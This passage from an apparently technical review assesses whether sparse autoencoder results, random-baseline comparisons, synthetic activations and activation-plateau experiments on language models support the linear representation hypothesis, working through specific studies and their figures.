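Synthetic activations are most useful for isolating a single cause. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to know why most latents are never active in SAEs trained on some models. They suspected a large constant offset in the activations. A latent whose encoder vector points away from the offset gets a strongly negative input on every text, so ReLU always sets it to zero. If γ is the length of the average activation divided by the overall size of the variation around it, the predicted share of latents that ReLU keeps inactive at the start of training is

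Φ(−4.26/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 4.26 is the value for 100,000 activations. This gives almost none for γ = 1, 20 per cent for γ = 5 and 39 per cent for γ = 15.

Simon and colleagues generated activations that differed only in γ, and the share of inactive latents closely followed the formula. Across 454 layers of real models, they found a rank correlation of 0.82. Subtracting the average activation removed the problem, which was severe in some protein and vision models but avoidable in the language models they tested. SynthSAEBench would not have revealed this problem because its bias has a length of only 0.5, compared with about 28 for a typical activation.

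Researchers can also use known features to check the scores they use for real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and added a perfect one, built from the true vectors and coefficients of the 4,096 most common features. The perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones on a popular score that measures whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted association from a probe.

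Another test, which measures how well a handful of latents can detect a concept, tracked true feature recovery better, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9. However, with only 16 latents, almost every SAE already detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### What failure under ideal conditions implies

Nonlinear features could explain why SAEs perform poorly on a language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SAEs also perform poorly on SynthSAEBench, where the features are linear by construction. They conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis".

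One objection is that 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features, so perfect recovery was never possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso respond that real SAEs face the same shortage and that a good method should still learn some features cleanly. The claim about real SAEs assumes that language models have more features than SAEs have latents. But SAEs can fail even without a shortage, because absorption and the failures in the simulation by Korznikov and colleagues both occurred with one latent per feature.

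The simulations therefore weaken SAE failures as evidence against linearity. Suppose we had expected SAEs to fail one time in ten on linear activations and every time on non-linear ones. A failure on a real model would then multiply the odds against linearity by ten. If the simulations lead us to expect failure nine times in ten on linear activations, the same failure multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

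An SAE's failure is still not evidence for linearity. It would be evidence only if SAEs failed more often on linear activations than on non-linear ones, and there is no reason to expect this. The claim that the linear hypothesis is not the bottleneck is true of SynthSAEBench because its activations are linear by construction. In a language model, the features could be partly non-linear and the SAE could also be flawed. Shi and colleagues, for example, note that a concept encoded along a curve has no single direction for even a well-trained SAE to recover.

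SynthSAEBench also reproduces several patterns from real models, such as Matryoshka SAEs detecting features well but reconstructing activations poorly. This shows that linear features are sufficient to produce these patterns, but non-linear features might produce them too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest simulating other hypotheses and comparing the results with language models.

They also describe the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a simulation can be harder than reality in some respects, for instance if it has more interference. Doing well on synthetic data doesn't guarantee success on a real model either. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's advantage did not carry over to a language model, which they attribute to their simplified setup.

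Better methods would make the simulations more informative about the hypothesis. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) presents its negative result as a gap between what can be recovered in principle and what SAEs recover in practice. If a new method closed that gap across a wide range of simulations but failed on a language model, that would be evidence that the model's activations are not sparse sums of feature vectors, or at least not sums like the simulated ones.

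## Learned feature dictionaries and random baselines

SAEs often fail to recover known feature vectors from artificial activations, but on real language models they have produced many latents that people can interpret. Researchers often cite this success as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The evidence is weaker if an SAE could do equally well without finding the vectors that the model uses. Several groups have tested this by randomizing part of the SAE or the whole language model.

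### The argument from interpretable latents

As Korznikov and colleagues recount, early SAEs trained on small transformers had latents for recognisable topics such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and openly available models. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe such results as empirical support for the hypothesis. The implied argument is:

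1. SAEs reproduce most of the variation in a model's activations using sums of a few vectors.
2. Many latents are active mainly on texts that share a concept people can name.
3. Some latents predict concepts accurately, and changing them changes the model's output in the expected way.
4. A dictionary could not do all this unless its vectors were close to the ones the model uses.
5. The model's activations are therefore sparse sums of such vectors.

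The first three steps are observations, and the conclusion depends on the fourth. Researchers can test the fourth step by building a dictionary that is unlikely to contain the model's vectors and checking how well it scores.

### Three partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. They compared them with three restricted versions:

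- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors stay random, so training can adjust only the thresholds at which latents become active and the vectors they add.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

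The researchers used four scores: explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, one language model described a latent based on the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. For sparse probing, the researchers picked the single latent that best indicated a concept, such as a person's profession, and measured its accuracy. For causal editing, they swapped latent values to change one fact while preserving others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. This score averaged success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

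The headline results look like a near tie: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, no single baseline achieved all three. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen one. These are the results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, with 160 active latents:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
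|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on sparse probing, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would never change the chosen fact but always preserve the others. The frozen decoder achieved almost nine tenths of the trained SAE's gain over 0.5 in probing, but only about a quarter of its gain in editing. The baselines also came close to the trained SAEs on editing at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, but this is uninformative because the trained SAEs themselves scored only 0.51 and 0.53.

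The trained SAEs were usually slightly better. With three training runs each, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

### How much a soft-frozen vector can learn

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is also the least random of the three. A vector at the limit of its allowed movement has the form

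0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (learned direction),

where the two directions are orthogonal. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 in a learned direction is very large.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting vector lying within the permitted distance of a given feature is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE succeeds without finding meaningful directions. But the calculation only rules out a latent aligning exactly with a feature. Among 73,728 random vectors, the closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, and training could raise this to about 0.67 without moving the vector beyond the permitted distance. A group of latents could align even more closely. If ten vectors each have a component of 0.6 along the same feature and unrelated random parts, their sum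 has a cosine of 0.92 with that feature. The causal editing test changes many latents at once, so such groups could improve the SAE's results on it.

The decoder vectors of ordinary SAEs may also move less than one would expect. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, when most decoder vectors were still close to their starting directions, and it finished at 0.86. The success of the soft-frozen SAE therefore shows that small movements are enough for good scores, which is a weaker finding than showing that random vectors are enough.

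The fully frozen decoder is a better test of the fourth step because its vectors cannot move towards the model's features at all. But its encoder still learns from real activations, and the version in the table uses random vectors drawn to match the overall spread of those activations. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43, while probing and editing results barely changed.

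The comparison with a frozen decoder therefore weakens probing accuracy more than causal editing as evidence for the learned vectors. Shi and colleagues describe another causal test, in which researchers used a few latents to control how a language model works out who receives something in a sentence, such as "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary". A dictionary with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

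### Autoencoders on random transformers

A different control trains the SAE as usual but randomises the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. In one of these versions, they randomised everything except the trained word vectors.

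To check that their interpretability score could be low, they also fed a trained model a fresh random vector every time a token appeared, so that even two occurrences of "dog" had nothing in common. SAEs trained on the resulting activations scored near chance. SAEs trained on the random transformers scored much higher, and for the largest model their scores overlapped with those for the trained model. The gap between trained and random transformers was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores could be used to tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

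A random network can have interpretable latents because its input already has structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of feature vectors, x = Dz, with the vectors in the columns of D. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The coefficients are the same and only the vectors have changed, so the output is still a sparse sum. The non-linear parts of a network complicate this, but in small simulations the outputs of random networks still looked sparse, sometimes sparser than the inputs.

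The simplest features of this kind are the tokens themselves. An SAE for the largest Pythia model had about 262,000 latents, more than five times the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it had room for a separate latent for each token. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

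The SAEs may have described the random models correctly. A random transformer may well have a direction for "the current token is 'dog'", and a latent for it would be accurate, but it would not be evidence of anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average interpretability score is insufficient evidence of learned computation. They do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more.

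A more discriminating test is whether the same latents reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although interpretability scores could remain high.

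Stability is better evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned, but it does not show that the latent is itself one of the model's features. Training can favour feature absorption, so repeated runs may well converge on the same wrong vectors, such as a blend of "animal" and "dog". Instability is also ambiguous. In a simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues, 20 of 100 true features shared a plane. The SAEs repeatedly found the plane but represented it with different vectors each time. If a real model has features that fill a plane, such as the weekday circle, SAEs could likewise find the right plane but learn different vectors in each run.

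### Do better scores mean better features?

The random baselines show that an SAE can score high without having the right vectors. A score could still be useful for comparing SAEs if it rose as they recovered more true features. Chanin tested this on artificial activations, using the 35 trained SAEs mentioned earlier. The tests included a negative control, which used features so rare that the SAEs had no latents for them. A valid score should not give an SAE credit for these features.

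Sparse probing had tracked recovery fairly well on other features, and it also passed this control, with a small or negative correlation. Targeted probe perturbation did badly. It deletes latents linked to one class (such as nurses) and checks whether this damages only the probe for that class. With the standard setting of ten deleted latents, its rank correlation with recovery was −0.03. On the negative control it was 0.42, so better SAEs scored higher only on features they had no latents for.

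The test for removing unwanted associations, which had underrated the perfect SAE, became misleading when it deleted more latents. With 500 deletions, SAEs with better recovery tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). On Gemma-2-2B, with the same number of deletions, scores on both this test and targeted probe perturbation fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

No one has run this check on the interpretability and causal editing scores, because they need real text and a real language model. The soft-frozen SAE came closest to the trained one on these two scores. The probing result does not contradict the frozen baselines, because a correlation among trained SAEs means that the better ones tend to score higher, and SAEs with the wrong vectors can still score well.

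Noise also makes small gaps hard to interpret. Chanin repeated each test five times on one SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For sparse probing with one latent, a difference between two single results was reliable only if it was at least about 0.035. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder at the same layer was 0.029, but Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training runs, so their figure is somewhat more precise. Reconstruction error was the least noisy measure in Chanin's comparison, but it was a poor indicator of feature recovery in the simulations.

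A comparison of causal effects between a trained SAE and a random baseline could also partly reflect where researchers measure those effects. They often measure a latent's importance by switching it off at the token where it is most active and recording how much the output changes. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the SAE. He trained six SAEs from the same starting values, two of them with soft-frozen decoders, and found that any two agreed on the token for only about 14 per cent of latents in Gemma-2-2B. Among latents that he could also measure at shared tokens, 7.6 per cent of the variation in effects appeared to come from the SAEs disagreeing about which latents mattered. This fell to almost zero when he used the same tokens for all six.

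Researchers can avoid these scores by testing whether SAEs help with a practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested how well they detect concepts under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. According to Chanin's summary, probes built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression. Logistic regression on activations is also a linear probe, so this result counts against the learned dictionary but not against linear accessibility.

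### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even the best SAEs reproduce activations imperfectly, and the missing part might contain features that don't fit the linear hypothesis. Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the error is e = h − ĥ. They fitted a matrix B to predict the error from the activation and split it into two parts:

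e = Bh + (e − Bh).

The first part is the linearly predictable error and the second is what the paper calls nonlinear error. The linear prediction explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of Gemma, larger SAEs with the same number of active latents had less linearly predictable error, but their nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. If this trend continues, making SAEs larger will not remove the nonlinear error.

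An SAE's error can be nonlinear even when the features are linear. Suppose an activation contains one linear feature with value x, and the SAE's latent outputs x if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The error is then x for values up to 0.5 and 0 for larger ones. No straight line fits this error, because the SAE applies a threshold to x.

The linear part of the error can also include features that are not single directions. If a model encodes a circle in its own plane and the SAE does not reconstruct that plane, the error is the activation's component in the plane. A matrix can extract that component exactly, so the whole circle counts as linear error. The linear error also includes features that the SAE has not learned but a linear probe can read. Neither part of the error therefore isolates violations of the linear representation hypothesis.

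Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear part consists mostly of errors that the SAE introduces. To test their method, they used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, since these are sparse sums by construction, and passed them through the SAE again. Adding noise to the SAE's output raised the estimated nonlinear error (correlation 0.90), while adding noise to the activations had little effect on it (0.14). The method did not work as expected on sums of random vectors, so the result may depend on how SAE vectors are arranged.

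On real activations, a second SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for one trained on the linear part. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. This is consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer undiscovered features, but the differences are small.

If the nonlinear error arose because the encoder chose the wrong latents, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a form of sparse coding that used the same dictionary. Total error fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part barely changed. The experiment cannot show whether the problem is the dictionary, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in simulations, or whether the activations contain something that no sparse dictionary can capture.

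The same study also reports a result in favour of the hypothesis, which is that a linear probe can predict an activation's squared length almost perfectly. This would follow if activations were sums of nearly orthogonal vectors that were each either absent or present at a fixed strength. Each feature would then add a fixed amount to the squared length, and a probe could add up those amounts. But a large constant offset could produce the same result. If every activation is an average μ plus a deviation δ, its squared length is

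‖μ‖² + 2μ·δ + ‖δ‖².

When μ is long enough, the middle term accounts for most of the variation, and that term is linear in the activation regardless of how the model encodes its features.

### A useful description of the activations

A sparse dictionary can be informative about data that wasn't made by adding its vectors together. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field trained a sparse code on photographs of natural scenes, and it learned small oriented edges like those that some cells in the visual cortex respond to. These edges describe photographs well, even though a camera doesn't produce a picture by adding edges together. Similarly, an SAE may give a short, readable description of a model's activations without containing the vectors that later layers use.

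The same layer can also have several good descriptions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared a model's own neurons with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to approximate a layer's computation. The researchers kept only the roughly 64 most active neurons for each token and treated a neuron's positive and negative values as separate features. These features were about as interpretable as the transcoders' features, many of which corresponded to single neurons. Comparing the transcoders only with random vectors would not have shown this.

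Interpretable latents are most useful as candidates for further tests. If researchers find an SAE latent for "the user is lying", they can test whether its vector detects lies in new conversations and whether changing it alters the model's behaviour, comparing it with a frozen baseline each time. Positive results would support a linear representation of that concept, regardless of the rest of the dictionary. Failure to find such a latent would be much weaker evidence against one, because the concept could be in the SAE's reconstruction error, spread over several latents or too rare for the SAE to learn.

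## Comparing artificial activations with real ones

Researchers can generate artificial activations that are sparse sums of feature vectors, as the hypothesis predicts, instead of fitting a dictionary to real ones. They then check whether real activations look the same or have the same effect on a model.

### What a simulation can establish

Some simulations only need to show that something can happen, so their artificial activations don't have to resemble those of a language model. For example, Chanin and colleagues used one tiny SAE to prove that feature absorption can occur with perfectly linear features.

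Researchers also use simulations to calibrate a method. If they simulate activations with ten active features, they can check whether their measure of sparsity returns a value near ten. They can use the result to interpret the measure on real activations, provided that the artificial activations are similar in the respects that affect the measure.

It is harder to use a simulation to decide between hypotheses, such as whether real activations are sparse sums or something else. A close match between simulated and real activations favours one hypothesis over a rival only if activations generated under the rival would match less closely. Most comparisons so far have used random noise as the rival, which hardly anyone believes describes a language model's activations.

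### Sparser than a Gaussian

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* reported an early comparison in 2023. Deng, Tao and Benton wanted a measure that would equal the number of active features if activations were sparse sums. They used sparse coding to find a dictionary and a list of non-negative coefficients for each activation, minimising the standard SAE loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients. They then divided the average loss by λ times the average of each activation's largest coefficient. If the dictionary reproduces every activation exactly with k equal coefficients, this normalised loss is k. If there are three coefficients of 2, 1 and 1, it is 4/2 = 2, because weaker features count for less. Reconstruction errors increase the normalised loss.

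On artificial sparse sums, the normalised loss stayed close to the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. Counting the non-zero coefficients overestimated this number. The normalised loss also clearly separated three sparse-sum datasets from three datasets of other kinds.

Deng and colleagues then applied the measure to token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. They tested small BERT models, TinyStories models, and models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. The embeddings of every model had a much lower normalised loss than data from a standard Gaussian distribution, and fell within the range where the measure had been accurate. They tested later layers only in BERT, and these also looked sparse, though the middle layers less so than the first and last.

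Data can easily look sparser than a standard Gaussian, however, because a standard Gaussian varies equally in every direction. Suppose some Gaussian data has 512 dimensions but varies in only ten of them. A dictionary with two vectors for each of those ten axes, one in each direction, can reproduce every point with at most ten active vectors, so the data would look sparse even though it contains no sparse features. Tightly clustered data would score even lower, close to 1, because one vector per cluster would be enough.

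The measure can also miss sparse sums. Deng and colleagues warn that it may work less well when features far outnumber dimensions, because the sums then start to look Gaussian. For example, if a million features had random directions and only one were active at a time, about 99 per cent of a sample of 10,000 activations would contain a feature that appears nowhere else in the sample. The activations would look almost exactly like 10,000 random directions, and no dictionary much smaller than the sample could describe them well. If language models have millions of features, as many proponents of superposition suspect, a score no better than a Gaussian's would not be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

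### Clusters and probe readings

In a post in *stefanhex's shortform*, the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim describes applying k-means clustering to activations from Pythia-70M. This method finds a fixed number of cluster centres and replaces each activation with the nearest one. With roughly 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, the centres explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance. Basic SAEs with the same number of latents did about as well, although better SAEs often exceeded 90 per cent. Heimersheim concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

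The comparison does show how far real activations are from a standard Gaussian. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions. If they were Gaussian with equal variance in every dimension, information theory implies that 16,000 clusters could explain at most about 4 per cent of the variance in new data.

The simplest sparse sums don't match the clustering result either. If 34 equally strong features with random directions are active at once, as in the earlier example, a cluster centre can capture roughly one of them, or about 3 per cent of the variance. A simulation with one dominant feature per text would be much easier to cluster. Since the linear representation hypothesis doesn't specify how strong features are, this mismatch may only mean the simulation has the wrong settings.

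Heimersheim points to another mismatch, in probe scores. In the earlier example, a feature's reading is about 1 when the feature is present and 0, give or take 0.21, when it is absent. Each feature is present on about one text in 480, so a histogram of the readings should have a large peak around 0 and a tiny one around 1. But Heimersheim reports that probes on real models typically give non-negligible scores for most tokens.

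He suggests that a probe may respond to several features at once, or that the feature may always be active in the texts researchers use. Both explanations are compatible with linear features. To test the first, researchers could simulate a probe that responds to a group of related features and check whether its readings are distributed like those of a real probe.

The sparse-sum picture also predicts that the point halfway between the activations of two texts with 34 active features each would have about 68 active features at half strength, which is more than a normal text has. A model would rarely if ever encounter such a point in ordinary use, but researchers can set an activation to it and observe how the model behaves.

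### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) tested how GPT-2 responds to small changes in its activations. They started from the theory that a network computing with features in superposition needs to suppress small errors, because every reading of a feature contains some interference, which could build up if each layer passed it on. If this is right, small changes to a real activation should have little effect on the network's output.

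Heimersheim and Mendel took activations from an early layer of GPT-2, at the last token of ten-token texts, and rotated them in random directions. In their examples, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They called this stable region around a real activation an activation plateau, and found none around random points drawn from a normal distribution.

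In a comment on the post, Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theory, argued that the results would follow even without superposition. Small changes to a text rarely change what should come next, so a model that performs well should be stable around real activations, but training doesn't require it to be stable around activations that never occur. Heimersheim replied that explaining the results still seems to require some kind of error correction, but agreed that it need not be the kind the theory describes.

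Plateaus alone are therefore weak evidence for linear features. They are more useful for testing simulations. If someone claims to know how a model builds its activations, artificial activations built that way should have plateaus too.

### Activations assembled from SAE latents

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, applied this standard to sums of SAE vectors. They used an existing SAE for an early layer of GPT-2, in which about 21 latents were active on a typical text. For each real activation (the base), they built an artificial one in one of these ways:

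- For **unstructured** activations, they replaced each active latent with one that was active about equally often, chosen at random from the ten closest matches. The new latent kept the old one's value.
- For **structured** activations, they also matched angles. They chose a new top latent (the one with the highest value) with a cosine similarity of about 0.42 to the old one. Then they chose the other latents so that their cosines with the new top latent matched those in the base activation.

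They compared both with real activations and with random points from a normal distribution that had the same mean and covariance.

In the first test, they moved 1,000 base activations towards each kind of target in steps of fixed length. After each step, they ran the rest of the model and measured how far the final-layer activation had moved. They mostly avoided measuring changes in the predicted probabilities, because these can jump even when the final activation changes smoothly. The final activation usually changed little at first and then jumped. On average, the steepest change came at step 41 for real targets, 43 for structured ones, 50 for unstructured ones and 52 for random points.

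Giglemiani and colleagues compared the full distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. To calculate it, they took the share of each group that had jumped by each step and found the largest difference between the two groups. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The distance from real targets was 0.45 for random points, 0.28 for unstructured activations and 0.11 for structured ones. The researchers concluded that real activations are not just a "bag of SAE latents" and that the relationships between latents matter.

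However, the structured activations had a built-in advantage. The value 0.42 is the average cosine between two real activations, measured from the SAE's constant vector, so it put the structured targets at about the right distance from the base. If a target is closer, each fixed step covers more of the journey and the jump comes sooner. An appendix repeats the test with 100 equal steps from base to target, whatever the distance:

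| Target | KS distance, fixed steps | KS distance, relative steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Unstructured | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Structured | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Structured, without the 0.42 rule | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Latents chosen at random | 0.39 | 0.19 |

(The fixed-step figures in the last two rows come from a repeat of the experiment, in which unstructured activations scored 0.31.)

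Without the 0.42 rule, the structured activations did no better than the unstructured ones in the fixed-step test. With relative steps, activations built from randomly chosen latents matched real ones at least as well as those built with the full structured recipe. The paper's text reports that they did worse, but its figures show otherwise. The first test therefore provides little evidence that the angles between latents matter. With relative steps, it still shows a large gap between sums of SAE vectors and random points, so the SAE's vectors seem to capture something that affects the model.

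Another problem is that the direction of movement was the target activation minus the base activation, so moving along it removed the old activation as well as adding the new one. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Daniel Lee (2024) called Heimersheim's earlier baselines flawed for this reason and proposed a baseline that doesn't use the original activation. Heimersheim later added a note to his post saying he had become less confident in its results about sensitive directions. The test by Giglemiani and colleagues also constructs its directions by subtracting the base from the target.

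In their second test, they looked for plateaus. They started from each kind of activation, moved towards a random point, and recorded how soon the final activation changed by a fixed amount. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Structured activations resembled random points, and unstructured ones were even less stable.

This result shows that the methods for generating artificial activations were incomplete. It doesn't refute the linear representation hypothesis, which says that activations are sums of feature vectors, not that every such sum is a plausible activation. A method that replaces latents one by one could combine "the current word is 'dog'" with "the current word is 'Tuesday'", which no text can do. Matching how often each latent is active doesn't prevent this, and neither method took account of which latents occur together.

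The same study found plateaus around SAE reconstructions of real activations. These reconstructions are also sums of SAE vectors, so sums with the right latents and values can have plateaus. But this isn't much evidence for linearity, because a reconstruction close to a real activation would probably lie on the same plateau however the model encodes its features.

The study covered one layer of one small model. In a later list of project ideas, Heimersheim wrote that his team had not managed to produce synthetic activations with plateaus like the real ones. He suggested making the problem a public challenge.

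### How plateaus arise

*Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that plateaus develop during training and become more sharply defined as training continues and as models get larger. Similar prompts tend to lie in the same region and lead to similar predictions. Plateaus are therefore a better sign of learned structure than interpretability scores, which SAEs can also achieve on random transformers. But the learned structure need not be linear, since a model that sorted texts into many separate categories could also have stable regions.

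Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attribute the effect mainly to the feedforward layers, which process each token separately. They compared real activations with three kinds of artificial ones:

- random directions with realistic lengths;
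- shuffled activations, in which each entry comes from a different real activation;
- points from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

Finlayson and colleagues measured how much an activation's length changes as it passes through the model. Each layer adds an update to the activation. If the update were unrelated to the activation, the two would be nearly orthogonal and the activation would grow. Real activations usually grew moderately. The shuffled and Gaussian ones shrank at many layers, which requires an update that points partly against the activation. After more layers, they began to grow at a rate closer to that of real activations, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

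At the best layer of each model, growth alone distinguished real activations from Gaussian ones almost perfectly. The probability that a randomly chosen real activation grew more than a randomly chosen Gaussian one was 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo.

They also traced a path between two activations and measured how much the layers stretched each part of it. Between real activations, a barrier of high stretching separated two regions of low stretching, while pairs of synthetic activations usually shared one region of low stretching. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with similar accuracy.

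These results show that matching the mean and covariance of real activations is not enough to imitate them. They are much stronger evidence against Gaussian noise than the comparison by Deng and colleagues. But none of the artificial datasets was built from feature vectors, so the experiment didn't test whether sparse sums of them would have done better.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether plateaus depend on particular directions. If a model suppresses interference but preserves features, it should be more sensitive to a change along one feature than to an equally large change split between two. They modelled the response to a change v as an increasing function of

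w₁|f₁·v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂·v|ᵖ,

where f₁ and f₂ are two orthogonal directions and w₁ and w₂ measure the model's sensitivity to each. If p is 2 and both weights are equal, only the length of v matters. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has less effect than either direction alone. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be larger by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

to have the same effect. This factor is 1 for p = 2, about 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3.

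In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for directions based on pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as gender, and 2.28 for the most active SAE latents. It averaged between 2.03 and 2.05 for random directions, principal components and differences between unrelated activations. The result for concept directions held in six models, but the effect is small. A typical value of 2.3 means that a mixture had to be only about 5 per cent larger than a change along a single direction.

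To calibrate the method, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied it to a small artificial network whose true features they knew. In this network, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. The modest values in language models could therefore mean that researchers have found only approximate feature directions, or that real models favour feature directions less strongly than the artificial network does. We can't tell from the calibration which explanation is right, because the network differs from a language model in many ways.

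The method has a further limitation. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also acknowledge another possible explanation for plateaus. If real activations lie on a curved surface, the model may push them back onto it after a small disturbance. Features would then not have to be directions that stay the same throughout the space.

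### When a good match changes little

Suppose we are considering three accounts of a model's activations: sparse sums of fixed vectors, features that lie on curves, and Gaussian noise. We run a test like the one by Deng and colleagues, and the activations look sparser than a standard Gaussian. The initial beliefs and the chances of passing in this table are invented:

| Account | Belief before | Chance of passing | Belief after |
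|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse sums | 45% | 95% | 51% |
| Curved features | 45% | 90% | 48% |
| Gaussian noise | 10% | 5% | 1% |

We get the last column by multiplying each initial belief by the chance of passing, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. Passing the test nearly rules out noise, but it multiplies the odds of sparse sums against curved features by a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. This ratio would stay close to 1 even if the simulated sums matched the real activations perfectly, as long as the curved simulation matched about as well.

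As with SAEs, the same reasoning applies to failures. If a crude recipe would probably fail to produce plateaus whether features are linear or curved, its failure is little evidence against linear features.

It is realistic to expect curved features to pass a test for sparsity. We can build a rival simulation by giving each feature its own plane and storing its value as an angle:

h = Σᵢ cᵢ(cos θᵢ uᵢ + sin θᵢ vᵢ),

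where uᵢ and vᵢ are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and only a few of the strengths cᵢ are non-zero. Suppose a dictionary has eight evenly spaced vectors for each circle. The nearest one is never more than 22.5 degrees from the true point, and by itself it captures 95 per cent of the squared length on average. A sparse dictionary would therefore describe these activations well with one active vector per circle, much as it would describe a sum of ordinary features.

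A better test would check whether activations also occur at angles between the eight vectors, much as Engels and colleagues did with times between two weekdays. If they don't, the vectors are more likely to be separate features. If this result had an 80 per cent chance under sparse sums and a 20 per cent chance under the other accounts, it would raise the belief in sparse sums from 51 to about 81 per cent.

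Testing new combinations of familiar features can distinguish clusters from sparse sums, because a sparse sum can predict their activations and a list of cluster centres cannot. This is one reason why Zhang and McCoy's experiment, which used only about 160 vectors to describe about 29,000 sentences, is more informative than high explained variance alone.

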